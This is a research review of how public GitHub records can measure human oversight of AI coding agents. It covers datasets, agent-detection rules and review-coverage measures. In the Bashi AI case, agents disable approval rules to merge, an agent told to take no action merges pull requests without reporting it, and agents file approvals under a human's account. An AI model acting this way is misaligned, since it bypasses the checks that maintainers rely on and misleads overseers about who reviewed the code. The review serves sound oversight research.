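# Studying Human Oversight of AI Coding Agents with Public Software Records

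## What public software records can show about human oversight

Coding agents are AI systems that carry out a software task over many steps. They read a project's files, edit them, run tests and submit the result. Many of them work on GitHub, a website where software projects keep their code and discuss changes to it. Anyone can see the history of a public project on GitHub, including the changes agents proposed, people's replies and the time of each event. Researchers call such by-products of work traces. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 changes that five coding agents had proposed across 116,211 projects by 1 August 2025. A growing number of studies use traces to examine how people supervise AI in ordinary work.

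The question matters for AI safety because many arguments for using agents depend on a human check. An agent may misread a request or open a security hole, but a person is supposed to review the work before it does harm. If that review is often missing or superficial, those arguments are weaker than they appear. Law and policy also rely on human checks. The European Union's AI Act requires human control over high-risk AI systems, and Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, object that such frameworks assume oversight is feasible without examining what it looks like in practice. Software is one of the few fields where outsiders can test that assumption on a large amount of real work.

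### One change, from the task to the revert

A worked example from Li and colleagues starts with an issue, which is a numbered entry on a project's page that describes a fault or a wanted feature. The project assigned the issue to Copilot, GitHub's own coding agent. GitHub keeps the issue's author and text and records the date of the assignment. But the part of AIDev that includes reviews and discussion covers 33,596 proposed changes and only 4,923 links to issues, so at most about 15% of those changes have a linked public statement of the task. For the others, the launcher (the person who gave the agent the task) may have typed the instruction into a private session, whose log does not appear on GitHub.

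Copilot then wrote the code and submitted it as a pull request, a proposed change that someone must merge before it takes effect. A pull request contains one or more commits, which are saved sets of edits, each with an identifier, an author, a message and a time. GitHub displays the edits line by line as a "diff". The pull request also has a title, a description and the name of the account that opened it. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), the agent opens the pull request, pushes its changes and only then requests a review. A study that measures review time from when the pull request was opened will therefore overstate how long the reviewer took.

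In the example, a human reviewer left feedback, and Copilot responded with another commit and a reply. Feedback on GitHub can be a remark in the general discussion, a comment on a particular line of the diff, or a review, which is a formal entry marked comment, approve or request changes. Each review includes the reviewer's account, the time and the identifier of the commit it applies to. The identifier matters here because Copilot's extra commit changed the code after the reviewer had looked at it, so an approval given before that commit would apply to an outdated version.

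The published example stops here, but suppose that a maintainer merges the change. The merge event records which account merged it and when. Some weeks later, a user reports a fault in a new issue, and the maintainer undoes the change with a revert. A revert is a new commit, usually with its own pull request, and it may be linked to the original only by a line in a message. A researcher who reads only the original pull request can easily mistake the change for a success. One of the questions Li and colleagues list for AIDev's users is which agent changes survive without a revert or an urgent repair.

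The label for a pull request's stage may not show whether a person has looked at it. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) sorted the histories of 29,585 pull requests from AIDev into three phases (created, review and revision) and two endings (merged, or closed without a merge). They counted a pull request as entering the review phase at the first review or the first request for one, whichever came earlier. They report that 90.3% of Copilot's pull requests reached that phase. But Copilot routinely requests a review itself, so some of those pull requests probably entered the review phase before any person had opened them.

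### Noticing, checking and stopping

For the purpose of studying these records, oversight means that a person has the chance to notice a problem, checks the work, and can stop or undo it. All three conditions are necessary. Someone who has full authority over a project but never looks at the changes is not overseeing it, and neither is a careful reader whose objections have no effect. The three conditions leave quite different traces.

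Timestamps show how long a change was open and whether the automated tests finished before the merge, so they indicate how much chance anyone had to notice a problem. Sometimes they prove that a check could not have happened before the merge. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a case at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. An agent merged a chain of seven pull requests in 58 seconds. Each merge altered the next pull request in the chain, so six of them were merged as versions that nobody had approved. The timestamps alone prove that the tests on those six versions started after the merges, by 8 to 11 minutes. The harm was limited because the merges went into side branches (separate working copies of the code) and an engineer approved the combined change before it reached the main branch.

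Someone can check code by reading a diff or trying out a new feature without leaving a trace on GitHub. A trace appears only if they then write a comment, submit a verdict or push a correction.

It is easy to see when someone used the power to stop a change, because requests for changes, closed pull requests and reverts all leave entries. It is harder to tell whether anyone had that power. Project owners can set protection rules, such as requiring approval before a merge, but Chung and Hassan note that only people with administrative rights can access those rules on GitHub. An outsider who finds a merge without a review cannot tell whether the project had no such rule or an administrator bypassed it.

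Manji, who had inside access, reports that in September and October 2026 agents at Bashi repeatedly switched the approval rule off, merged changes and switched it back on. Much of this happened under a declared emergency. The login that let an agent approve a change also let it suspend the approval rule. In August, an agent explicitly told to do research and take no action had merged two pull requests, which the team discovered through a routine query, not from the agent's report.

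### What 17 developers described

Developers may do much of their supervision before a pull request exists. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 12 did so daily. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and distinguished four forms of oversight work.

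Control in advance means setting limits before handing over a task. Developers wrote instruction files for the agent, listed things it must never delete, or confined it to an isolated environment. Their effort varied widely. One participant treated the instruction file as the most important asset and revised it constantly, while another used the default settings. A third had no say because another team had set up the agent.

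In joint planning, the developer and the agent work out a plan before the agent writes the main code. Participants drafted and argued over plans, split work into pieces small enough to test separately, and sometimes wrote the core of the solution themselves. They did this partly because a good plan leaves less to repair later. One participant saw the need for planning after an agent made an important technical decision, forgot it, and made a different one hours later.

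Participants rarely monitored the agent during a run. Most never looked at its reasoning, and those who did only skimmed it. Participants noticed problems from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suggest that the tasks were too small to be worth watching, since agents in production work typically finished within about a minute.

Participants discussed reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other form of oversight, and they reviewed it more closely when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another, who was building prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Each correction meant more reading, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code too. To cope, participants took shortcuts. They judged the agent's plan instead of its code, treated passing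 tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries and function names, and trusted the agent where they lacked the knowledge to judge.

A pull request record captures these forms very unevenly.

| Form of oversight work | What public records can show | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Instruction files, if the project publishes them with its code; nothing in the pull request itself | Personal settings, lists of forbidden actions, isolated environments |
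| Joint planning | The issue, if there is one, and any plan in the description | The conversation with the agent and the plans the developer rejected |
| Monitoring during the run | Comments that redirect the agent once the pull request is open | Watching, pausing, and runs that the developer stopped and restarted |
| Review afterwards | Reviews, comments and later commits in the pull request | The same reading, testing and correcting before the pull request opened |

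The interviews are an early and narrow sample. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and nearly all had generous resources. The researchers say that the division into four forms partly reflects their questions about before, during and after. Participants may also have overstated their own diligence.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents on their own tasks for about 40 minutes, then asked them to draw the process. The resulting framework has seven stages, including planning, monitoring, review and "Wait", when the agent is running and the developer has turned to something else, such as another agent or, for one participant, YouTube. Both this study and the 2025 interviews found periods when nobody watched the agent, though perhaps for different reasons. Most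 runs in the 2025 interviews were too short to be worth watching, while some in the 2026 study were long enough for developers to do something else. Park and colleagues also saw developers correct the agent's code by hand and then check it again. If developers do this before submitting a pull request, the commits may mix their edits with the agent's, and the pull request will look as though it needed no correction.

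### What an approval or a missing review stands for

The central difficulty in this field is that very different behaviour can produce the same record. Chung and Hassan note that in their data, a 30-second approval and a thorough review look identical in a pull request's timeline. Comments help somewhat, but an approval without a written comment shows only which account approved which version, and when.

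An approval also does not have to come from a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September 2026 that administrators can let its AI reviewer submit approvals that count towards the number a project requires. The setting is off by default, and GitHub's documentation says that the reviewer otherwise leaves a "Comment" review, which does not count. Researchers can exclude approvals that carry Copilot's name, but agents' approvals at Bashi were harder to identify. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, 263 changes reached the company's main branch, excluding routine bot updates, and every one had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub displayed each as an ordinary approval by Manji, the technical lead. Manji had made some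 of these decisions and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which. About 2,240 saved session files showed that agents had issued the commands, but not who had made each decision.

The study covers one small company that uses agents unusually heavily, and Manji, who wrote it, also ran the system it describes. The 27% is therefore weak evidence of how common the practice is elsewhere. But the study shows that a project's records can satisfy a two-person rule even when nobody, including the named approver, can say afterwards whether a second person looked.

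Approvals that a person did decide on can also mean different things. One of Bashi's two engineers told Manji that review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided. The same engineer approved two changes on condition of a further fix. GitHub has no conditional approval, so both counted as full approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. Even reading every line may be a weak check. One participant in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

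Merge events have a similar weakness, because the account that merged a change does not show whether a person oversaw it. Chung and Hassan found 54 merges by automated accounts. In 33 of these, a person had already reviewed the change, so the bot only carried out the last step. The other 21 had no recorded review phase, and the logs do not show whether a person had set up an automatic merge or an agent had acted alone.

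Public records can also miss reviews that took place. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) warns that maintainers may inspect a pull request without leaving a comment, but it counts pull requests without comments as unreviewed because the data cannot distinguish the two cases. GitHub also prevents people from approving pull requests opened by their own account, so someone whose agent works through that account cannot record an approval, however carefully they read the code. When Copilot opens the pull request under its own name, the approval of the person who requested the work does not count towards the required number of approvals, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. On a project with only one active maintainer, that maintainer therefore has little reason to file a review.

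The share of changes with a recorded human review can be higher or lower than the share that a person checked. Suppose public records show that 40 of 100 merged pull requests have an approval from a person's account. If 10 of those approvals were given without reading the change, but the people who launched the agents carefully read 30 of the other 60 changes on their own machines, then people checked 60 changes. The records would look the same if 30 of the approvals were given without reading and nobody read the other 60 changes, in which case people checked only 10.

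Public records can be more reliable for comparing the amount of checking in two groups of changes than for measuring the amount in either one. If unrecorded checking and empty approvals are equally common in both groups, a difference in recorded review still suggests a difference in checking. But that condition can easily fail if developers change how they work. A developer who starts testing an agent's work privately before submitting it may leave fewer comments afterwards, so the record would show less review even though checking had increased.

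## Choosing the data and finding the changes that agents wrote

To compare how people review agents' changes with how they review each other's, a researcher needs a source of records and a rule for deciding which changes an agent wrote. A poor choice of either can make reviewers appear to treat the two groups of changes differently when they don't, or hide a real difference.

### What each source records and leaves out

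GitHub publishes a stream of public activity. Each event in it, such as a new pull request, a review or a push (an upload of commits), includes details called a payload. According to GitHub's *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API*, users could query the last 90 days of events until 30 January 2025, and only the last 30 days after that. A script that collects events every two months would miss about half of them under the new limit. Researchers who need a longer history can use GH Archive, an independent project that saves the stream hour by hour.

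The GitHub API, an interface through which programs request data, gives much more detail about each pull request. But it describes only the current state of a project, and it returns nothing if the owner has deleted the project or made it private. In a small check, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) sampled 30 projects that had used the agent OpenHands and retrieved 28 of them. The lost projects are unlikely to be a random selection, because people delete failed experiments more readily than successful ones. The surviving projects may therefore make agents' work look better than it was.

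World of Code is a research collection that copies the history kept by Git, the program in which projects store their commits. It covers more than 180 million projects from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and smaller sites, and links commits to their authors, files and projects. GitHub, not Git, stores pull requests and reviews, so researchers can use World of Code to identify commits that agents wrote, but not to tell whether those commits came through a pull request or whether anyone reviewed them. Its most recent months are also incomplete. In its April 2026 snapshot, commits by agents and by people both fell by about half in the final month. Khosravani and Mockus attributed the drop to incomplete data for that month and ended their trend in March.

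AIDev is the easiest source to start with because its pull requests are already labeled with an agent's name. However, its 28,875 reviews and 19,450 comments on particular lines all come from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks for projects they like). Popular projects probably have more people available to review, so review coverage may be higher there than on GitHub generally. In the full dataset, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accounts for 87% of the pull requests and Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, for less than 1%, so an average over all the pull requests mostly reflects Codex.

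Coding agents expose different amounts of their work in public. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, cite merge rates of 86.6% for Codex and 63.2% for Copilot, taken from a public tracking site on 20 October 2025. Codex users tend to correct the agent's work privately before a pull request exists, while Copilot opens a draft pull request and users correct it in public. When drafts are excluded, Copilot's merge rate rises to 93.1%.

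| Source | What it records | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's event stream, saved by GH Archive | Public pull requests, reviews, comments and pushes as they happened | Many details after 7 October 2025 |
| GitHub API | Full pull requests with their reviews, comments and commits | Projects that owners later deleted or made private |
| World of Code | Commits, authors and files from many hosting sites | Pull requests, reviews and comments; many of the newest commits |
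| AIDev | Pull requests by five agents, with reviews for a subset | Everything after 1 August 2025; all other agents |

### A break in the data on 7 October 2025

GitHub announced that on 7 October 2025 it would remove several fields from event payloads to make the stream faster. Pull request events would lose fields that were slow to generate, and push events would lose their commit summaries and counts. Reviews, comments and several other kinds of event would lose the "author_association" field, which describes an account's relation to the project, such as member or first-time contributor.

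A researcher who looks for Claude Code's work by searching the commit messages in push events for its signature will find nothing after the change, because the events no longer include those messages. Most researchers would notice that the data had changed. The problem is harder to notice if a script uses author_association to count reviews by project members and treats an empty field as "not a member". Reviews by members then appear to collapse in October 2025. Agents were spreading quickly at the time, so a researcher could easily conclude that maintainers had stopped reviewing.

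Robbes and colleagues note that Claude Code's standard workflow did not include pull requests until 29 September 2025, eight days before the cut. A jump in Claude Code pull requests that autumn could therefore be real, even if a simultaneous fall in a measure of their review could come entirely from the missing fields.

The removed fields remain available through the API, and the events still contain the identifiers needed to look them up. It is safest to look them up for the whole period, including the months when the payloads still had them. Otherwise the study switches in October from values recorded at the time to values fetched later, and an account that was an outsider when it wrote a comment may since have become a member. The lookup will also fail for deleted and private projects, so the details missing after October will be concentrated in projects that are no longer public. Before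 plotting any behaviour, a researcher should plot the daily share of events in which each field is filled in, which would also reveal the trial removal that GitHub scheduled for 8 September.

### Signals that an agent was involved

Robbes and colleagues built their detection rules by reading the agents' documentation, examining projects that used agents, and testing each candidate rule with GitHub searches and manual checks. They dropped rules that produced too many false positives. For example, Aider, a terminal-based agent, often reads its instructions from a file named CONVENTIONS.md, but many projects use that name for advice to human developers.

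An agent's changes are easiest to find when it has its own account, as GitHub's Copilot agent and Devin do, because a researcher can list that account's activity. Many other agents commit under the developer's name and add a signature at the end of the commit message, usually a line beginning "Co-authored-by". In October 2025, Robbes and colleagues found about 2.7 million matches for the address that Claude Code puts in this line, compared with 38,200 commits with Claude as the author. Aider instead adds "(aider)" to the developer's name in the author field.

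Branch names are particularly useful for studying pull requests. A branch is a separate line of work in a project, and some agents begin the branch's name with their own name. Robbes and colleagues counted about 2.1 million matches for "codex/" and 338,000 for "copilot/". The prefix is visible even when the pull request comes from the developer's own account. Some agents also label their pull requests.

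Configuration files, such as CLAUDE.md or those in a .cursor folder, hold an agent's settings and instructions. They show that somebody set up an agent in a project, but not that the agent wrote a particular pull request. Researchers can still use them to spot projects whose "human" pull requests may include agents' work. Developers who want to keep such a file private often name it in .gitignore, a list of files for Git to leave out of the shared history. That list is usually public, so it can suggest that somebody set up an agent even when the configuration file is missing.

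Signals of agent use go out of date quickly. AGENTS.md began as an instruction file for Codex, but other agents adopted it, so it now indicates only that a project uses some agent. Cursor, an AI code editor, moved its rules from a single file to a folder. Robbes and colleagues therefore started a shared collection of signals that lists when each one is valid.

### What the 2026 census found

Khosravani and Mockus searched World of Code for four types of trace: agents' own accounts, signatures in commit messages, tags in authors' names, and configuration files. They then checked samples by hand to estimate each type's precision, the share of its matches that are correct. They did not test branch names. The table gives their results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

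| Signal | Example | Precision, October 2025 snapshot | Precision, April 2026 snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | Devin's account | 100% (96.0–100) | 100% (96.0–100) |
| Signature in the commit message | "Co-authored-by: Claude" | 75.0% (64.5–83.2) | 90.5% (83.0–94.9) |
| Tag in the author's name | "(aider)" | 78.9% (63.7–88.9) | 86.8% (72.7–94.2) |
| Configuration file | CLAUDE.md | no figure | 92.0% (81.2–96.8) |

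The paper reports 495 hand-checked labels, but the sample sizes it lists add up to 485. The 92% for configuration files measures how often the files really were agent configuration files, not whether anyone used the agent. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, 63.6% also had at least one commit with a Claude account or signature. The others may have used the agent without leaving such a trace, or not used it at all.

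The percentages for signatures and name tags are averages over several agents, so they should not be applied to any one agent. Some individual rules were inaccurate. One rule searched for "Claude" in authors' names and matched people called Claude. None of its eight sampled matches was correct in the first snapshot, and half were correct in the second. A search for "codex" in commit messages returned commits about other things with that name, so the researchers narrowed it to two exact phrases.

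A rule can also miss nearly all the commits it is meant to find. For Replit, an online coding service, the phrase "Generated by Replit" matched 385,668 commits in the December 2024 snapshot but only four in the October 2025 snapshot. Relying on that phrase alone would suggest that Replit's agent had almost disappeared. When the researchers also searched for a second line that Replit puts in its commits, the October 2025 count rose to 312,705.

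The census's best-known result concerns Claude Code. In the October 2025 snapshot, a search for the agent's own account found 28,154 commits. Adding message signatures brought the total to 850,157, so the account search alone had found only 3.3% of the detected commits. Khosravani and Mockus present this as a case for combining methods, but the figures can also be read as showing that the account was the wrong place to look for Claude Code. Of the 28,154 commits from the account, 21,971 also had a signature, so signatures alone would have found about 99% of the total. The right place to look was the account for Devin and the author's name for Aider. In the December 2024 snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus found only four Aider configuration files but 25,215 commits with the Aider tag in the author's name.

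### Pull requests and commits show different agents

Khosravani and Mockus also compared their October 2025 commit counts with AIDev.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The two columns show how completely an agent can be missing from one kind of record. Codex and Cursor usually submit pull requests. Maintainers often "squash" these when merging, which means GitHub replaces all the commits with a single new one, and the agent's name can be lost. Claude Code usually signs commits, which may not belong to a pull request that AIDev's rules would pick up. The columns do not show which agent did more work, because pull requests and commits are different units and the commit data run about three months longer.

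AIDev and the commit search also have few projects in common for these agents. Over AIDev's period, the commit search found 7,102 projects using Claude Code, 79% of which are not in AIDev. It found only 37 of the 84,704 Codex projects in AIDev. Devin, which leaves traces of both kinds, is the exception, and 3,657 of its 4,747 projects in AIDev also turned up in the commit search.

The choice of record also affects which kinds of work a study covers. Khosravani and Mockus sorted Devin's pull requests and commits by the type of task given in their titles and messages. New features made up 45% of the pull requests but 21% of the commits, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. The two samples came from different projects, which may explain some of the difference. But a reviewer may well treat a small fix differently from a new feature, and in a study of only one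 kind of record, an effect of the task would then look like an effect of the agent.

This leaves a gap for research on oversight, because GitHub attaches reviews to pull requests, where Claude Code is hardest to find. Some of its signed commits are probably in pull requests that people opened under their own names and that a researcher would class as human. Searching the commits in all of these seemingly human pull requests for agents' signatures is therefore a sensible first check. It will miss changes made without a pull request, for which GitHub may have no review record.

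### When the attribution itself changes

Attribution depends on software settings that users can change. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, note that Claude Code has a setting that removes its traces from commits, and that Codex users can change the prefix of its branches. In earlier work, they also found instruction files that told the agent never to sign a commit. More than 40% of the projects with some sign of an agent had none in their commits, although some of those projects may have set up an agent and never used it.

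Companies can hide agents' work too. On 31 March 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had confirmed the accidental release of internal source code for Claude Code, about 500,000 lines. *Inside Claude Code*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an "undercover mode" in that code, which lets the agent commit to public projects without a signature or other sign of its involvement. The security company Trend Micro describes the mode as a module for Anthropic's staff, meant to stop the agent from revealing internal information such as model code names. The leaked code shows that the mode existed but doesn't show how often anyone used it. Because it was for one company's staff, it probably has little effect on a large sample, but it could matter in a study of projects to which Anthropic's employees contribute.

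Commits can also credit an AI tool that was not used. The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits* reported that Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, added a line crediting Copilot to commits even when developers had turned its AI features off. Dmitriy Vasyura, the Microsoft developer responsible, admitted that the editor should not have labelled commits as AI-generated when no AI was involved. TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'* reported that Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119.

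The false credits remain in projects' histories unless somebody removes them. An entry on the code site of 3GPP, which sets mobile network standards, identifies one such commit and contains a request for a corrected message (*Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*). Developers on most projects probably never noticed the false credits. Counting every co-author line that names Copilot would include these commits, so for the period when the faulty versions were in use, it is clearly better to exclude them by requiring the Copilot agent's own account.

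Writing style is weaker evidence that an agent wrote a change than explicit attribution. Robbes and colleagues suggest that unusually thorough commit messages or frequent emojis might help to find unlabelled agent work, provided that researchers test such clues carefully. But since October 2025, Copilot can suggest the commit message when a person edits a file on GitHub's website (GitHub, 2025), so a message that reads like an AI's may describe a change that a person typed.

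### How hidden agent work shrinks a difference

Undetected agent work usually ends up in the human group, where it distorts the comparison. Suppose that 14% of human pull requests and 50% of agent pull requests go unreviewed, a gap of 36 percentage points. Now suppose that 30% of the pull requests labelled "human" are really agents' work, and that they go unreviewed as often as other agent pull requests. The rate in the "human" group is then

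0.70 × 14% + 0.30 × 50% = 24.8%

and the gap shrinks to 25.2 points. Nobody's behaviour has changed, but the study now understates the difference by almost a third and makes people's own changes look much less well reviewed than they are.

Errors in the other direction shrink the gap further. If *c* is the share of the "human" group that is really agent work, and *f* is the share of the "agent" group that is really human work, then

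observed gap = (1 − *c* − *f*) × true gap

With *c* at 30% and *f* at 10%, the observed gap is 0.6 × 36, or 21.6 points.

Hidden work can also create a false trend. If the hidden share of the "human" group rose from 10% one year to 30% the next, and reviewers behaved as before, the group's unreviewed rate would rise from 17.6% to 24.8%. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that reviewers were becoming careless about each other's work, perhaps because reviewing agents' work had tired them out.

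The formula holds only if the misplaced changes receive the same review as the rest of their true group, and hidden agent work may not. Someone who removes an agent's signature might be a careful developer who has rewritten most of the code and sees it as their own, or someone hiding the agent from maintainers who would object. In the first example, the gap would stay at 36 points if 14% of the hidden pull requests went unreviewed, the same rate as for human ones, but would fall to 19.2 points if 70% did.

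Some evidence suggests that unmarked agent work is common in newer projects. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much!*, compared about 12,800 projects created after August 2025 with about 127,700 older ones. The median commit classed as human added 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the newer ones, almost as many as the median of 30 for AI-assisted commits in the older projects. The researchers consider such a jump in human output implausible and suspect that many of these commits came from agents that left no signature.

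Part of the jump may instead come from new projects writing code from scratch, which takes larger commits than maintaining existing code, and from the study admitting only projects that had already reached 5,000 lines. The researchers say their hypothesis needs further study. Even so, drawing a "human" control group from new projects in 2026 is risky.

### Checking a detection rule

A study that relies on detection rules should test them on its own data, because a precision figure from another year or another mix of agents may not apply. It should first draw a random sample of matches for each signal and each agent and check them by hand. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If all eight matches in a sample are correct, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is only about 68%, compared with 96% when all 92 matches in a sample are correct. Khosravani and Mockus aimed for 30 matches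 for the agents that mattered most to them and eight for the others.

Anyone checking whether an agent wrote a change needs evidence beyond the signal that flagged it. Someone who sees only a line crediting Copilot will accept the false credits from Visual Studio Code along with the genuine ones. The discussion in the pull request, the project's instruction files and the account's other activity can help. Researchers can also write to a sample of the developers and ask. Such checks are worthwhile. Duma and colleagues, for example, removed 1,044 mislabelled pull requests before measuring review.

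The study should then report precision separately for each signal. A pooled figure gives more weight to signals with more matches, so a large and reliable group, such as the matches from Devin's account, can keep the figure high even when a small group has many errors.

Recall, the share of all agent work that the rules find, is much harder to measure. Checking a sample of the "human" group will reveal some missed cases, but an agent's change that left no trace looks just like a person's. The 850,157 Claude Code commits are therefore a minimum, and the 3.3% is a share of detected commits, not of all the commits Claude Code helped to write.

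Robbes and colleagues tried to estimate how many projects their rules had missed. Among older projects with files or .gitignore entries that indicated an agent, 64.7% also had agent commits. Another 15,015 projects had agent commits but no such files. If agent commits revealed the same share of agent users in this group, it would contain about 23,200 of them, and overall adoption would be 32.9% of projects instead of 26.5%. This assumes that developers who leave no files sign their commits as often as those who do. Someone who hides the files may well turn off the signatures too, so even 32.9% may be too low.

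Since recall is unknown, researchers should run the main analyses under both a strict and a loose rule. A strict rule might accept only an agent's own account or its standard branch prefix. A loose rule might accept any agent signature in the pull request's commits or any mention of an agent in its description. The strict rule lets fewer human pull requests into the agent group, but it also puts more agent work in the control group if every other pull request counts as human. It is usually better to leave uncertain cases out of both groups, then check how much the results change when those cases are added to either one.

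Suppose the gap in review is 36 points if the study leaves out the uncertain cases and 25 points if it counts them as human. Researchers can then conclude with some confidence that agents' changes go unreviewed more often, but they should report the size of the gap as a range. Leaving cases out can also skew the comparison. A stricter definition of a human change draws more of the control group from developers and projects that avoid agents altogether, and they may review code differently for reasons unrelated to agents.

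## Measuring whether a person reviewed a change, and who it was

After separating agents' pull requests from people's, researchers usually measure review coverage, the share of merged pull requests in each group that received at least one human review. But they differ on what counts as a review and whose reviews count, and these choices can determine whether people appear to review agents' work more or less often than each other's.

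### Four ways to count a review

| Measure | A pull request counts if | What can slip in |
|---|---|---|
| Any review | Any account, including a bot, reviewed it or commented on it | Automatic comments that nobody read |
| Any human review | At least one person reviewed it or commented on it | An author's replies on their own pull request |
| Formal review by a non-author | An account other than the one that opened it submitted a review or, in stricter versions, an approval | The launcher, if the agent opened the pull request; an agent using a person's account |
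| Independent review | A person other than the author reviewed it | The launcher, unless the study counts the launcher as the author |

These measures can produce very different results from the same data. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, compared 1,059 agent pull requests with 953 human ones that the same maintainers had handled. An account other than the author's had reviewed or commented on 89% of the ag
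pull requests and 95% of the human ones, which suggests that nearly all of them were checked. But a third party had approved only 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones. Much of that gap may come from one project, crewAI, where third parties approved 31 of 283 agent pull requests and 205 of 284 human ones.

Approvals need more careful counting than comments, because each one applies to a single version of the code. Manji accepted an approval only if it came from another account, preceded the merge, applied to the final commit, was that reviewer's latest review and had not been dismissed. GitHub can dismiss an approval when someone changes the code afterwards, and at Bashi AI it did so on 84 of 332 pull requests (25.3%) in less than three weeks. Reviewers approved nearly all 84 again. The dismissed approvals stay in the history, so a script that counts them will credit reviewers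 with approving code they had not seen.

The approvals that agents submitted through Manji's account passed all these tests. Of the 71 changes that depended on these approvals, 57 also showed signs that the engineer making the change had used an agent. The records of these 57 changes show one colleague approving another's code, although one agent had at least helped write the code and another had submitted the approval.

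### Human participation in AIDev

Duma and colleagues counted any human review in AIDev's curated subset of 33,596 agent pull requests. They first had to find automated reviewers that GitHub lists as ordinary users. They flagged accounts whose names contained strings such as "ci" or "automation", then inspected by hand each one with at least 10 interactions. This removed 588 supposedly human comments from agents' pull requests and 539 from people's. Leaving these comments in would have raised the count of human comments by about 5% for agents' pull requests and 12% for people's, making people's work look better reviewed than it was.

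No recorded review existed for 61.4% of the agent pull requests. Agents alone had reviewed another 22.7%, people and agents together 12.0%, and people alone 3.9%. People therefore took part in 5,350 pull requests, or 15.9%. (At one point the paper's text overstates the share of reviewed pull requests with both kinds of reviewer as 40.34%; its table gives 31.09%.)

AIDev's human sample covers only some of the repositories. In the repositories with both agent and human pull requests, people took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. In the remaining repositories, which supply 23,980 of the agent pull requests, the rate was 10.2%. Comparing the 15.9% for all agent pull requests with the rate for the human sample would therefore suggest that people were half as likely to look at an agent's work, when almost all of the gap is due to differences between repositories.

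Within the shared repositories, the result still depends on the measure.

| Measure | Agents' pull requests (9,616) | People's pull requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Any review, including by agents | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Human reviewers only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

Agents' work looks slightly better reviewed in the first row and far worse in the last. But the last row is a poor measure of human oversight because it doesn't count pull requests that a bot has commented on, even if a person also read the code carefully.

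Duma and colleagues also sorted the human comments into three classes by matching word patterns. Steering comments name an agent and tell it to do something, such as fix a failing test. Automation comments are commands to testing systems and similar tools. Everything else, including "thanks" and "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), counts as "human review". The researchers tried to separate such remarks from substantive criticism, but gave up because annotators often disagreed. In a hand check of 800 comments, the rules had put 772 (96.5%) in the right class.

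In the shared repositories, steering made up 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests and 1.6% on people's. Comments classed as human review made up 65.5% and 93.6%. Participation rates were therefore nearly equal, but what people did differed. Someone who tells an agent to fix a test is clearly present and able to intervene, but may be continuing the original task without having read the code. The paper also doesn't mention excluding comments by a pull request's own author. The 30.1% is best read as the share of agent pull requests on which a person wrote something. It leaves out approvals given without a comment, and may include pull requests where the only person commenting was the one who launched the agent and was giving it instructions.

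### From mid-2025 to early 2026

AIDev ends on 1 August 2025, too early to show how projects adapted to agents. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) includes data covering a longer period. Most of the paper builds a theory of code review from blog posts and Reddit threads, but an appendix reports a GitHub study that the researchers had found hard to interpret.

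They started from a public collection of pull requests opened between May and November 2025 and kept the repositories with at least ten stars, one agent pull request and one human pull request, which left 16,317. They sampled 3,000 of these, in proportion to the number of repositories at each level of activity and agent use, and could retrieve 2,860. They then downloaded each repository's pull requests from January 2020 to February 2026, more than 2.5 million in all. They identified the agents' pull requests by branch names, account names and details of the first commit, and counted anything without such a sign or a bot label as human.

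In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, while the share for people's pull requests had barely moved and was about 14%. The share of repositories that merged every agent pull request without review fell from 34% to 13%. Among projects that merged some work unreviewed, 69% of agents' test changes were merged without review, compared with 41% of their restructuring changes and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. The researchers suggest that projects chose what to review by how risky it looked.

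Merging slowed over the same period. The median agent pull request took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026, while the median for human pull requests rose from about five hours to eight. Agents' pull requests also attracted less discussion. Of these, 50.2% had no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human pull requests, and 27.8% had more than 20 comments per thousand changed lines, compared with 34.5%.

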